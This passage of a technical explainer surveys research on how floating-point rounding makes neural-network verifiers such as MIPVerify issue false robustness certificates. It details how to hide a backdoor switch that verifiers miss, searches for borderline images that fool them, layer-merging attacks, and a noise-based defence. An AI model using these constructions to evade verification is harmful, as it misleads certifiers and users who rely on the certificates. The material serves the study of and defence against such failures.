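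An experiment with smaller weights would have helped to separate these explanations, because the 1 cannot be absorbed when ω is well below 2^53, but the published runs started at 2^54. Any one solver could also conceivably contain an ordinary programming error. *MIP-DD* (2024), a paper on a debugging tool, counts 51 MILP-related bugs that SCIP's developers fixed between versions 8.0.1 and 8.1.1. However, three separately developed solvers are unlikely to have shared a bug that affected every one of these networks.

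The experiments therefore give strong evidence that limited precision caused the false certificates, but weaker evidence about which operation was responsible. This matters for repairs because making the solver add terms in the same order as the deployed network would remove the suspected cause, but would not correct an error in the last digit of B or stop the solver from discarding a coefficient.

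### Why a tighter tolerance is not a repair

Jia and Rinard write that parameter tuning cannot fix a verifier that models floating-point arithmetic incorrectly. One reason is that solvers limit how far a user can tighten their tolerances. Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol* page gives a minimum feasibility tolerance of 10^−9, and CPLEX has the same limit. A violation of that size, multiplied by 2^54, is still about 18 million. CPLEX allows an integrality tolerance of zero, but IBM warns that rounding may still leave small deviations from whole numbers.

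A tolerance determines which violations the solver accepts and does not affect the precision of its calculations. If presolve computes 2^54 + 1 and gets 2^54, changing the tolerance does not recover the lost 1.

For very large numbers, even the default tolerance is too strict for floating-point arithmetic. When C is on, its output must equal ωB − ωK + 1. This holds exactly at the true solution, where B, K and C are all 1. But a solver that adds the terms in an order that loses the 1 to rounding gets 0 on the right-hand side and computes a violation of 1, a million times the tolerance. It may then reject a correct counterexample. Gurobi describes the same danger for variables as large as 10^10. A tolerance of 10^−6 then requires a relative accuracy of 10^−16, which leaves no room for rounding error, so the solver may reject the true optimum as infeasible.

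Tightening a solver's tolerances can increase the number of false certificates. IBM warns that if the feasibility tolerance is too low, CPLEX "may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible". The manual for the AIMMS modelling system gives the same warning about CPLEX's integrality tolerance on its *Integrality* page and about Gurobi on its *Feasibility* page. A user who tightens these settings may get fewer false counterexamples but more lost solutions, and a verifier can check only the counterexamples.

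Hoen and Gleixner lowered SCIP's feasibility tolerance from 10^−6 to 10^−9. SCIP then produced considerably fewer false solutions, but its solutions to some problems were still slightly infeasible. The search trees also grew, which increased running times and the number of leaves where an error could occur. For one problem, Hoen and Gleixner could no longer confirm SCIP's result.

A tighter tolerance sometimes helps. Yet Another Math Programming Consultant (2009), a blog on optimisation, discusses a big-M problem in which a user got CPLEX to reach the correct value of 21 either by turning off presolve or by lowering the feasibility tolerance to 10^−9. But the user stopped both runs as soon as that solution appeared, before CPLEX had finished the rest of the search, which a certificate of robustness depends on.

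## A backdoor that verification did not see, and a defence by adding noise to the weights

A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a network and can later trigger with a chosen pattern in the input. Zombori and colleagues built one by attaching their small network, as a switch, to a classifier of handwritten digits. The switch responds to the top left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image. As long as that pixel stays below 0.05, or about 13 levels on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, the classifier works as before. Above 0.05, the switch turns on and every prediction moves up by one class, so the network classifies a 3 as a 4 and a 9 as a 0. An attacker could replace this shift with any other behaviour.

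The host network has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and Tjeng and colleagues had used it to evaluate MIPVerify. They put its adversarial error (the share of test images with a violating input) at 4.38% for radius 0.1, which includes images the network misclassifies without any change.

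Ordinary testing does not reveal the switch. Zombori reports that the extended network gave exactly the same outputs as the original on the unmodified test images, so its accuracy was still 98.11%. When the corner pixel was raised far enough to trigger the switch, the network output the shifted class every time.

### Why the result was exactly 4.38%

At radius 0.1 the corner pixel can take any value from 0 to 0.1, and the switch is on in the upper half of that range. So if the original network classifies an image correctly, the extended network misclassifies half of the allowed inputs around it. Images that the original network misclassifies already count as errors. The extended network's true adversarial error is therefore 100%.

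MIPVerify, running on Gurobi, reported that 438 of 10,000 images (4.38%) were vulnerable. Its certificates for the other 9,562 were false, both for the executed network, which shifts its predictions, and for the real-arithmetic network, where the switch works the same way.

The result matches the clean network's because of how the switch fails. When the corner pixel is above 0.05, the neuron that controls the switch should output 1, which is the remainder after two terms of size 10^17 cancel. If the solver loses the 1 to rounding, the neuron outputs 0, the same as its correct output when the pixel is below 0.05. The switch then never turns on in the solver's version of the problem, which leaves only the original classifier. Rounding causes no error when the pixel is below 0.05, so the solver handles those inputs correctly and finds the same 438 images as before.

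This makes the error hard to notice from the result alone. A buyer who knew this network's published figure would take 4.38% as confirmation that nobody had tampered with the network.

### Attacks that found the backdoor

A check that needs much less computation would have exposed this version. Zombori and colleagues ran two standard attack programs on the extended network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error, succeeded on more than 30% of the images in 40 steps. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, succeeded on more than 90%. Each attack succeeds on less than 3% of the images on the clean network.

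PGD succeeded partly by luck. The switch's output is flat on both sides of the threshold, so it provides no gradient for PGD to follow. But the original classifier's gradient often happened to push the corner pixel above 0.05. The Brendel–Bethge attack started from random images, and in most of these the corner pixel is already above 0.05.

Zombori and colleagues also tried a more complicated trigger, replacing the single pixel with a 3 × 3 block in the same corner, where about half the pixels had to be above 0.05 and the rest below. Both attacks then succeeded only as often as they did on the clean network. Zombori calculates that with a checkerboard pattern the triggered region fills 1/512 of the search volume. That is large enough that 5,000 random points inside the radius would almost certainly include one that triggers the switch. But each further pixel halves the region, so a 5 × 5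 block would reduce it to about one part in 34 million. Zombori also suggests feeding the switch from a second neural network that recognises some symbol, in which case the trigger could be almost anything.

Running an attack alongside a complete verifier is therefore worthwhile, because a single counterexample refutes a certificate. But a careful attacker can make sure the attack program fails to find one.

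### Runs on other verifiers

Zombori and colleagues also ran three other verifiers on the backdoored classifier. Every allowed region contained a counterexample, so every "safe" answer was a false certificate.

| Verifier | Images | Answered "safe" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify with Gurobi | 10,000 | 9,562 | 438 vulnerable |
| Neurify | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| nnenum | 980 | 180 | 800 unknown |
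| RefinePoly | 980 | 33 | 947 failed to decide |

The last three rows come from the same preliminary, untuned series of runs as the tests of the small network on other verifiers, and some are more informative about rounding than others.

Neurify's result is the most dramatic but probably the least informative. Zombori and colleagues had to fix an unrelated indexing bug before it would run. On the clean classifier, it stopped with errors for some images and never finished for others, though its answers were correct when it did finish. On the backdoored classifier, it always finished and answered "safe", at radii of both 0.1 and 1. A radius of 1 covers every possible image, so "safe" would mean that the network assigns all images to one class, which is false even without a backdoor. Zombori and colleagues saw infinities and NaN ("not a number") values among the bounds and suspect an implementation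 fault. The enormous weights may well have caused those values, but a complete breakdown of the calculation is a different failure from losing a 1 to rounding.

Nnenum had a limit of one minute per image. Its developers knowingly accepted ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, so its design does not rule out this kind of error. It never answered "unsafe", although half of each region was unsafe. It made no false claim about the 800 images it left undecided, and a user who knew how it performed on the clean network might have found such a high number suspicious.

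RefinePoly belongs to ERAN, a verification toolbox from ETH Zurich. It combines DeepPoly, a method whose developers present it as sound under floating-point arithmetic, with a MILP solver that settles cases DeepPoly leaves open. On the clean classifier it certified 928 of the 980 images, all correctly. On the backdoored one it certified only 33, but one false certificate is enough to show that a verifier is unsound. Zombori and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the published results for this tool even on clean networks, and they warn that their figures may be slightly off.

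ReluVal does not appear in the table because the available version could not process convolutional networks. It succeeded on the small network without a linear or integer solver, which suggested that such solvers were the weak point.

### Solvers and bound propagation

A 2025 rerun by Szász and colleagues, a group that included two members of the original team, gives this explanation firmer support. They tested the same backdoor on a newer set of verifiers. MIPVerify and RefinePoly missed it again, and so did MN-BaB, which splits the problem into cases and reasons about several neurons together. Beta-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ did not miss it when they calculated in 64-bit arithmetic.

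Szász and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical weaknesses in solver optimisation, which the backdoor exploits and which sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have. Bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time, in much the same order as the network processes an input, without rearranging the whole network as a system of constraints or merging terms from different places.

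For the neuron that controls the switch, the upper bound is the sum of 10^17, −10^17 and 1. If the verifier adds the bias of 1 last, as the network does, it gets 1. A verifier that adds the bias too early can still get a valid bound by rounding upwards. The binary64 numbers near 10^17 are 16 apart, so 10^17 + 1 becomes 10^17 + 16, and subtracting 10^17 leaves 16. This bound is loose, but it allows the neuron to be positive, so the verifier keeps the switch in its calculation.

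The comparison between DeepPoly and RefinePoly is the most informative, because RefinePoly is DeepPoly with a MILP solver added, and only RefinePoly issued false certificates. However, DeepPoly and DeepZ are incomplete verifiers, which can avoid certifying a false claim by issuing no certificate, without detecting the backdoor. They are also not safe against numerical attacks in general, since Szász and colleagues built other backdoors, triggered by the machine that runs the network, that defeat them too.

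Zombori tried to repair MIPVerify while keeping the solver. His modified version loosens each constraint by a fixed relative amount and widens the bounds on each neuron by an estimate of the rounding error. On the first 100 test images, it still did not reliably find the backdoor, but it consistently returned "possibly adversarial" instead of certifying the image. This result meant that the solver had found a supposed counterexample that the network classified correctly.

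Zombori considers this promising as a hint that something is wrong, but the hint is weak. Only 9 of the 100 supposed counterexamples were more than 0.05 away from the original image, the distance at which the switch turns on, so the solver was mostly reporting points outside the triggered region. The warning is therefore useful only if the same program certifies most images on the clean network. The change does at least turn a false certificate into an undecided case, which is safer.

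### How noise upsets the switch

Zombori and colleagues propose a defence that changes the network instead of the verifier. Before verification, they replace every weight and bias w with a random number drawn uniformly between w − ε|w| and w + ε|w|. With ε = 10^−9, each parameter changes by at most one part in a billion.

They considered giving the verifier higher precision than the network. That might stop this attack, but it would allow the opposite one, in which the network relies on a rounding error that occurs when it runs but not in the more precise verifier. They therefore assume that both use binary64.

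Ordinary networks barely react to noise of this size. The switch does react, because it depends on two very large numbers being exactly equal. In the small network, neuron C receives ωB − ωK + 1, where B and K are both 1 over the lower half of the input range. With noise, its input there becomes

ω(1 + u₁)(1 + u₀) − ω(1 + u₂)(1 + u₃) + 1 + u₄,

where each u is an independent random number between −ε and ε. The pair u₁ and u₂ comes from the two large weights, u₀ and u₃ come from the biases of B and K, and u₄ comes from the bias of C. The products of two u's are negligible, so the input is very close to 1 + ω(u₀ + u₁ − u₂ − u₃).

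For ω = 2^54 and ε = 10^−9, the product ωε is about 18 million. The input of C, which used to be exactly 1, now lies between about −72 million and 72 million. Its distribution is symmetric around 1, so it is equally likely to fall above or below 1. The chance that it lands between 0 and 1, where the old ambiguity could survive, is about one in 54 million.

Suppose the noise makes the positive product larger by 10 million. The input of C is then 10,000,001, or 10,000,000 if the solver rounds away the 1. The neuron is on in either case, so the solver does not remove it and can find the inputs that the neuron controls. The network also keeps its hidden behaviour, because any clearly positive signal turns the switch on.

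If the negative product is instead larger in magnitude by 10 million, the input of C is −9,999,999 or −10,000,000, and the ReLU returns 0 in either case. The input of C can't go any higher, because B only falls as x grows, so the switch stays off for every x. The noise has removed the backdoor, and a verifier that reports no backdoor is right about the perturbed network.

Rounding can still occur in both cases, but it no longer determines whether C is positive. The same argument applies to the disguised networks that spread ω over many layers, where the noise from the separate weights accumulates. Zombori and colleagues estimate that n layers increase the relative noise on ω by a factor of about √n, or roughly 7 for 50 layers, so the disguise makes the switch more fragile.

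### What the defence detected

For the small and the disguised networks, Zombori and colleagues kept only the perturbed copies whose switch still worked, which was about half of them. MIPVerify with Gurobi found the counterexample in every copy they kept, at noise levels of 10^−3, 10^−6 and 10^−9.

Zombori and colleagues measured how much the noise reduced the digit classifier's accuracy and how well it helped MIPVerify detect the backdoor. The accuracies are averages over ten perturbed networks. The adversarial errors are MIPVerify's results at radius 0.1. For the backdoored network, they again chose a perturbation that left the switch working, so the correct figure in the last column is always 100%.

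| Noise ε | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, backdoored | Reported adversarial error, clean | Reported adversarial error, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.11% | 98.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| 10^−9 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 4.38% | 98.3% |
| 10^−6 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 4.38% | 91.03% |
| 10^−3 | 98.10% | 97.25% | 4.37% | 75.85% |

Adding noise to the clean network at the two lower levels, 10^−6 and 10^−9, did not change MIPVerify's answer for any test image.

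The defence works well as a test for a backdoor at all three noise levels, because even 75.85% is too far above 4.38% to overlook. But it does not make individual certificates trustworthy. MIPVerify still missed the counterexample, and so falsely certified the network as robust, for 1.7% of the images at the lowest noise level and about 24% at the highest.

Oddly, less noise reveals more. Zombori does not have an explanation but guesses that larger noise leaves a larger difference between the two big products. With ω = 10^17, this difference is around 10^8 at the lowest noise level and 10^14 at the highest. Numbers of that size enter the solver's constraints and may cause new errors there, which is consistent with the guidance in solver manuals on badly scaled problems. But the trend rests on three networks, with one selected perturbation per noise level, and could be partly due to chance.

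Stronger noise reveals the backdoor without a verifier. At ε = 10^−2 the backdoored network's accuracy falls to 37.44%, and at 10^−1 to 11.18%, about the same as guessing, while the clean network still scores 98.11% and 97.88%. Zombori attributes this to a side effect of how the team attached the switch. They had added 1,000 to each of the ten class scores to keep them positive, and 1% noise on a bias of 1,000 can move a score by 10, enough to change the predicted class. An attacker could avoid this with a different design, so a drop in accuracy under noise is not a dependable test for a backdoor.

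### Using the perturbed network

Since the noise disables the switch only half of the time, a single clean result does not show whether the network that the supplier submitted has a backdoor. Zombori and colleagues offer two remedies. The verifier can repeat the process with fresh noise. The chance that the noise disables the switch every time halves with each repetition, so ten repetitions bring it below one in a thousand. Alternatively, the certifying body can approve the perturbed network and require the supplier to deploy that one. Then, if the noise has disabled the backdoor, the deployed network is free of it.

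The second option takes less computing time because it may need only one verification run, and each run can take hours over a full test set. But it works only if the deployed file contains the perturbed weights. If a supplier had the perturbed weights approved and then shipped the originals, the backdoor would still work.

ε must be small enough not to disturb the network's normal behaviour, and εω must be much larger than 1. Both conditions are easy to meet in binary64, and Zombori and colleagues chose ε = 10^−9. But a library that stores weights in binary32 rounds away a relative change that small, because neighbouring numbers in that format differ by at least 6 parts in 100 million. The two large weights would become equal again, which would restore the switch. Such a network would need noise nearer 10^−6, which did no measurable harm to this classifier.

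### Attacks that the noise would not disturb

Binary64 addition absorbs a term only if it is smaller than the large numbers by a factor of about 10^16. The noise works because, at a relative size of 10^−9 on those numbers, it is millions of times larger than the hidden term and overwhelms it. The defence should also work against other switches that depend on large terms cancelling exactly, as long as separately perturbed weights produce those terms. Zombori likewise limits his claim for the defence to exploits based on numbers that cancel perfectly.

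A solver can also fail without such cancellation. Zombori points out that the designer of a ReLU network can freely choose the scale of its hidden values. Multiplying the weights and biases leading into a layer by 10^10 and dividing the weights leading out by 10^10 does not change the network's function in real arithmetic, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The solver's tolerances do not change with the scale, so at values near 10^10 it may reject a correct counterexample. Changing each weight by a billionth of its value barely changes that scale.

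Zombori describes this as something attackers could exploit but has not demonstrated a backdoor that uses it. He and his co-authors conjecture that other numerical attacks exist, and they offer the noise only as a defence against their own attack. Adding noise takes so little computation that there is little reason not to do it, but if a network passes, that shows only that it does not contain this kind of switch.

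The defence also does not help when nobody has tampered with the weights. Jia and Rinard started from pretrained networks and searched for inputs on which a complete verifier wrongly claims robustness. Adding a little noise to the weights of such a network produces another ordinary network, and an attacker who has this copy can run the search again.

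## False certificates for ordinarily trained networks

In their main experiment, Jia and Rinard trained two image classifiers, did not change the weights afterward, and looked for images for which MIPVerify issues a false certificate. Murray credits them as the first to obtain false certificates from complete verifiers through rounding. Jia and Rinard presented the work at the Static Analysis Symposium in October 2021.

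In an ordinarily trained network, no neuron adds 1 to 10^17, and most rounding errors in the class scores are around a millionth. An error that small changes the predicted class only if two scores are almost tied. The attacker therefore needs an image that the verifier certifies even though the correct class is barely ahead somewhere within the radius.

### Why a barely robust image always exists

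For an image x, let f(x) be the smallest margin by which class t leads on any allowed input within the radius. If f(x) is positive, the network is robust for class t at x. Jia and Rinard prove that if a continuous network is robust for class t at some image and does not put every image in class t, then for every positive number E there is an image x₀ with 0 < f(x₀) < E.

The proof uses two images, x₊ and x₋. The network is robust at x₊, so f(x₊) is positive. It puts x₋ in another class, so the margin at x₋ is negative, which makes f(x₋) negative. The function f is continuous because a small change to an image changes the scores and the set of allowed inputs only slightly. On the straight line from x₊ to x₋, f therefore takes every value between f(x₊) and f(x₋), including some between 0 and E.

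For example, a network with a single pixel x and margin x − 0.5 is robust at radius 0.1 for every x above 0.6. At x₀ = 0.6000001, the worst allowed input is 0.5000001, where the margin is 10^−7, so the certificate for x₀ is true in real arithmetic. But if rounding lowers the executed network's margin at that input by 2 × 10^−7, the network chooses the other class.

ReLU networks are continuous, so the result covers nearly every useful classifier. Better training can change which images are barely robust, but some always will be.

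### Five implementations and their errors

To find out how close to a tie they had to get, Jia and Rinard measured the rounding errors of their MNIST network. They took the first test image that the verifier certified and, by at most 10^−6, changed the pixel with the most influence on the scores. No ReLU switched on or off, so in real arithmetic the scores would have changed in proportion to the change in the pixel. The computed scores jumped irregularly, usually by more than the pixel had changed.

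The size of the jumps depended on the code that PyTorch used for the convolutions. Jia and Rinard compared two implementations for CPUs and three for Nvidia GPUs. Four had errors of roughly similar size, and the fifth had errors about 100 times larger. The fifth uses the Winograd algorithm, which needs fewer multiplications because it first adds and subtracts groups of inputs.

The five implementations add and multiply in different ways, so their rounding errors differ. When an image's top two scores are nearly tied, one implementation may round the margin between them to just below zero while another rounds it to just above. One implementation may therefore misclassify an image that another classifies correctly, so Jia and Rinard ran a separate search for each.

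### The three steps of the search

The search starts from a test image that MIPVerify certifies. Jia and Rinard dim it by multiplying every pixel by a factor α between 0 and 1. They look for a value of α at which the verifier certifies the image but fails to certify it if α is lowered by 10^−7. Repeatedly halving the interval would take about 24 calls to the verifier. Robustness need not decline steadily as the image gets darker, but one such value is enough. The solver often became extremely slow near that value. When it did, they stopped halving the remaining interval, divided it into 16 parts, and tried the values of α at the divisions.

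The verifier certifies the resulting dimmed image x₀, so it returns no counterexample. To find the worst input, the one where the right class leads by the smallest margin, Jia and Rinard require the margin to exceed some amount τ everywhere within the radius. They only have to change the bias of the last layer to do this. If τ is slightly too high, the verifier returns an input x₁ whose margin doesn't exceed τ. They narrow τ down until the highest value that the verifier certifies and the lowest that it fails to certify are less than 10^−7 apart. The margin at x₁ is then almost the smallest in the whole region. This step needs a complete verifier, because an incomplete one could fail to certify τ without returning x₁.

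The last step runs the network itself rather than the verifier. Jia and Rinard make random changes of about 2 × 10^−7, or one twenty-thousandth of a grey level, to patches of x₁ and keep those that lower the margin computed by the implementation under attack. If a change takes a pixel outside the allowed region, they move it back. Since x₁ is already almost the worst input, the changes can hardly lower the exact margin further, but they change the numbers that the implementation rounds. The attack succeeds when the computed margin falls below zero.

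A successful pair cannot be dismissed by claiming that the second image lies slightly outside the radius. Measuring the distance takes one subtraction per pixel, so no error accumulates. Jia and Rinard also required the pair to meet the limits after conversion to binary64, the format Gurobi uses.

### Results and failures

One network classified MNIST digits and the other classified CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs in ten classes. Both were small convolutional networks. Jia and Rinard trained them to withstand PGD attacks and added a penalty that keeps more ReLUs from switching, which speeds up verification. The networks are therefore more robust than usual, but nobody designed their weights to cause rounding errors. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of the MNIST test images at radius 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255, or two grey levels.

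The verifier was too slow for a large test, so Jia and Rinard drew 32 certified images at random from each collection and limited each solve to 360 seconds. Across five implementations, the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

| Convolution implementation | MNIST, successes out of 32 | CIFAR-10, successes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
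| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |
| Total | 16 of 160 | 66 of 160 |

On one MNIST image, a 7, the attack succeeded against all five implementations. The correct class led by 2.5 on the certified image but trailed on the adversarial images, by between 1.2 × 10^−7 and 3.6 × 10^−7 in four implementations and by 0.00069 in the Winograd version. The smaller gaps are one, two and three times 2^−23, the spacing of binary32 numbers between 1 and 2, so these scores were nearly as close as they could be without tying.

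Solver timeouts explain 100 of the 238 failures. For 14 MNIST images and 6 CIFAR-10 images, the verifier never produced an x₁, so there was nothing to perturb for any of the five implementations. The other 138 failures came in the random search. Timeouts probably contributed to these too, because they can end the narrowing of α or τ early and leave x₁ with a margin too large for rounding to overcome. The Winograd results fit this explanation. The Winograd implementation's larger errors could overcome larger margins, and it failed on only 12 of the 44 images that reached the random search. The other four implementations failed in 126 of 176 cases.

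Among the images that got this far, attacks also succeeded more often on CIFAR-10 (51%) than on MNIST (18%). This may be partly because colour images have three values per pixel, which makes the sums longer, and each extra term can add to the rounding error.

These rates do not estimate how often a certificate is false in ordinary use, because the attack makes each image borderline on purpose.

### The objection that the images are synthetic

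Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, point out that Jia and Rinard's false certificate is for a dimmed copy of a test image, not for the test image itself. The adversarial image lies outside the certified radius of the original. Jin et al. present their own attack as stronger because it leaves the test images unchanged.

Their attack adjusts the radius instead of the brightness. It moves a test image towards the decision boundary in steps of 10^−5 until the predicted class changes, and measures how far the image has moved. It then runs a verifier on the original image with exactly that distance as the radius. If the verifier certifies the image, the certificate is false, because the moved image is a counterexample.

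On an ordinary MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons and 96.73% accuracy, the attack found a misclassified image near each of 9,671 test images. A MILP verifier running on Gurobi wrongly certified 1,531 of these test images (15.83%). When training forced the hidden layer's weights and biases to be positive, the verifier wrongly certified 60.76%. Beta-CROWN, one of the bound-propagation verifiers that did not miss the backdoor in binary64, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images (2.6%) on a very small network that only distinguishes 0 from 1.

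Some of these successes may come from rounding error in how Jin and colleagues measured distance. They used Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and in the neural network tests they calculated it in ordinary floating point. If the result is rounded down, an image just outside the radius counts as inside. Jin and colleagues also attacked linear classifiers of MNIST digits, using both this measure and a stricter one that always rounds the distance up. The attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of images for a given classifier with the ordinary measure, but on at most 0.16% with the stricter one. They did not report the stricter test for neural networks, so the 15.83% could shrink considerably under it. The pairs in Jia and Rinard's experiment do not have this weakness.

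Both attacks require choosing either the image or the radius to suit the other. A test image would be borderline at a radius fixed in advance only by coincidence. This limits the practical damage, but the verifiers are still unsound because a certificate is supposed to hold for whatever image a user submits. In Jia and Rinard's threat model, the attacker can submit any input, including a dimmed photograph.

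### Which network the certificates are false of

All 82 certificates are false for the implementation that was attacked, because it assigns the adversarial image to a different class even though the image is a representable input within the radius. The same certificate may still be true for another implementation, so it could be false on a GPU running the Winograd code and true on a CPU.

It is an open question whether the certificates are also false for the real-arithmetic network. The dimmed image may be robust in real arithmetic, with a tiny positive margin at x₁ that becomes negative only when the network runs in floating point. But the solver also makes errors, for which Jia and Rinard allowed 3 × 10^−6, and most of the negative margins they show for the four more accurate implementations are smaller than that in magnitude. The exact margin could therefore be negative, in which case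 the certificate would be false for the real-arithmetic network too.

The evidence is clearer for the Winograd implementation. A computed margin of −0.00069 is more than 200 times the allowance for solver error, so nearly all of it must come from rounding in the network's execution. The exact margin could still be slightly above or below zero.

A program could evaluate the network on each adversarial image using fractions, which involve no rounding. The certificate would be false of both networks if the exact margin were negative, but a positive margin would rule out only that image as a counterexample in real arithmetic. Jia's public code repository, *realadv*, provides the trained weights, attack logs and adversarial images needed for this check.

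Because of the solver's tolerances, the certificate is not a reliable statement about the solver's own constraints either. The experiment shows that the verifier and the executed network disagree, but not how much each contributes to the disagreement.

Szász and colleagues later objected that the attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions. In the experiment, Gurobi ran in binary64 and PyTorch in binary32. If the network had run in binary64 too, its rounding errors would have been about 500 million times smaller. The search narrows the margin only to about 10^−7, so random changes would almost never have succeeded unless the solver's own error had already pushed the margin below zero.

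The objection seems right about this search but less convincing about the weakness behind it. The five implementations all work in binary32, yet their errors differ by a factor of 100. Zombori and colleagues built their attack on such differences, with the verifier and the network both in binary64. The proposition also sets no lower limit on the margin, so barely robust images exist for binary64 networks too, but a solver with a tolerance of 10^−6 cannot locate them. Murray approached the decision boundary without a solver and found counterexamples for binary64 networks, although only at radii of 5 × 10^−15 or less and against a certifier that calculates exactly.

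### CROWN and the merging of layers

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that encloses each ReLU between straight lines and uses them to bound the network's output. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed, borderline ones, whereas MIPVerify certified them all. CROWN over-estimates the range of possible outputs by much more than the rounding errors, so it stops certifying an image well before the image becomes borderline.

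This protection is a side effect of CROWN's over-estimation, and an attacker who chooses the weights can remove it. CROWN needs to over-estimate only at ReLUs that might switch within the region. If every ReLU before a neuron is always on, that part of the network is linear, and CROWN can bound it exactly apart from rounding.

Verifiers usually merge such layers to save time. They multiply the weight matrices together and apply the product to the input, while the executed network passes the input through one layer at a time. The two methods agree in real arithmetic but may differ with rounding. For example, an input of 7.89 might pass through two layers that multiply by 1.23 and 4.56, with each result rounded to three significant decimal digits. Merging the layers first gives a weight of 5.61 and an output of 44.3. Running them in turn gives 9.70 and then 44.2. If the class changes at 44.25,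 the verifier and the network assign the input to different classes.

Jia and Rinard built a network around this difference. It takes a 13 × 13 image and passes it through a convolutional layer, two layers of 16 neurons and a single neuron u. The class scores are u and the constant 10^−7. The weights are random, but Jia and Rinard chose the biases so that, for every allowed input around a given image, all the earlier ReLUs are on and u is 0. They made the bias of u as large as these conditions permit, so at the worst allowed input the sum inside u is just short of positive.

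CROWN proves that u never fires, so the second class always wins by 10^−7, and it certifies the image as robust. By design, the certificate is correct in real arithmetic. The attacker can also find the worst input easily without a verifier, because the network is linear up to u and each pixel can simply be moved by the full radius in whichever direction raises u. From there, random changes like those in the first attack soon made the computed u exceed 10^−7 in all five implementations.

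The attacker can hide the suspiciously small lead of 10^−7 by multiplying both scores by 10^7 and limiting them to the range from −2 to 2. The certified scores then become 0 and 1. If rounding makes u equal to 3 × 10^−7, the executed network's scores are 2 and 1. The attacker can also spread the multiplication over several layers that each multiply by 10. Jia and Rinard expect similar constructions to work against complete verifiers, which also merge layers, but they tested this one only on CROWN.

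### Claiming slightly less than the verifier proved

The attack on trained networks finds errors only at the very edge of the certified region. Jia and Rinard reject two simple remedies because no existing floating-point complete verifier guarantees that a network certified at one radius is robust at a slightly smaller one. The first is to claim robustness at a slightly smaller radius than the one verified, for example 0.09999 instead of 0.1. The second is to accept a certificate only if the correct class leads by some minimum amount.

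For trained networks, the remedy works better than that answer suggests. On the digit 7 that fooled all five implementations, the margin falls from 2.5 at the centre of the region to about zero at its edge, an average of 25 per unit of radius. At that rate, reducing the radius by 0.00001 would restore a margin of about 0.00025, which is nearly 700 times the largest error shown for the four more accurate implementations but less than the Winograd version's error of 0.00069. This is a rough estimate, since the margin may not fall at a steady rate, but it shows that the right deduction depends on code that the verifier never examines.

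Murray provides further evidence that the danger is small when nobody has tampered with the weights. He searched for false certificates around unmodified test images at standard radii, using three ordinarily trained networks and a certifier that over-estimates how sensitive a network is, and found none. His search could have missed some, and a complete verifier has no such over-estimate to offset rounding errors. Murray also found that adding large biases that cancel each other in real arithmetic was enough to produce false certificates at the same radii.

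Jin and colleagues argue that no fixed deduction is safe, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. They construct a linear classifier with weights of 3.3 × 10^−9 and a bias and inputs of 3.3 × 10^9. The error in its certified radius can reach about 1,000, so an attack would still succeed after a deduction of 0.1. A proportional deduction of only a billionth would more than cover the error in this example, because with 1,000 inputs the radius is about 3 × 10^16 and the error is about 3 parts in 10^14.

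Reducing each certified radius by a fixed proportion fails against the networks built by Zombori and colleagues. MIPVerify certified their backdoored digit classifier at radius 0.1, although the trigger is only about 0.05 away, so the radius would have to be cut in half. No fixed proportion is enough for their one-input network. MIPVerify certified it at radius 1 around 0.75, where the nearest counterexample is 0.25 away. A radius of 1 around 0.51 covers the same range of inputs, but the nearest counterexample is then only 0.01 away. Requiring a minimum lead would not catch that error either.

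Jia and Rinard add that errors can be large even without an attacker, since earlier researchers had seen MIPVerify return NaN values for networks with some of their weights removed.

A safety margin is therefore a reasonable precaution for a network that the user trained and runs on known code, but it does not make the verifier's answer a proof. That would require proving an upper limit on the combined error of the verifier and the implementation, which Jia and Rinard call extremely challenging. In 2021 they knew of no attempt to do so for the accelerated code that deployed networks use. A verifier that used such a limit would also no longer be complete, because it could not certify images that are robust by less than the limit. As alternatives, they suggest exact MILP solvers, solvers that use directed rounding, and networks whose values are coarse enough for rounding to remove the errors.

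## Networks that behave differently on different machines

The attacks on ordinarily trained networks worked only where two class scores were almost tied. Szász and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) built classifiers that get 98% of test images right in one computing environment and almost none right in another, with the same weights and images.

Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors, which can make them theoretically sound, meaning that their certificates are true of the network computed in real arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove, using only three numbers, that such a verifier may still not be practically sound, because its certificates can be false of the network as executed.

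### A correct interval that misses the computed result

Let ω be 2^53 in binary64, or 2^24 in binary32. Representable numbers just above ω are 2 apart, so the format can store ω and ω + 2 but not ω + 1. Consider a neuron that adds 1, 1 and ω.

Interval arithmetic with directed rounding keeps a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate result. At each addition it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. If the verifier computes (1 + 1) + ω, the additions give 2 and then ω + 2 without rounding, so the interval contains only ω + 2, the correct sum in real arithmetic.

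A machine that starts with ω gets ω instead, because ω + 1 is halfway between two floating-point numbers and rounds to ω, and the same happens when it adds the other 1. This output lies outside the verifier's interval. A certificate that the output exceeds ω + 1 would be true of the network in real arithmetic but false of the network as this machine runs it.

Changing the machine's rounding mode does not help. Rounding down or towards zero also gives ω. Rounding up gives ω + 2 after the first addition and ω + 4 after the second, which is above the interval rather than below it.

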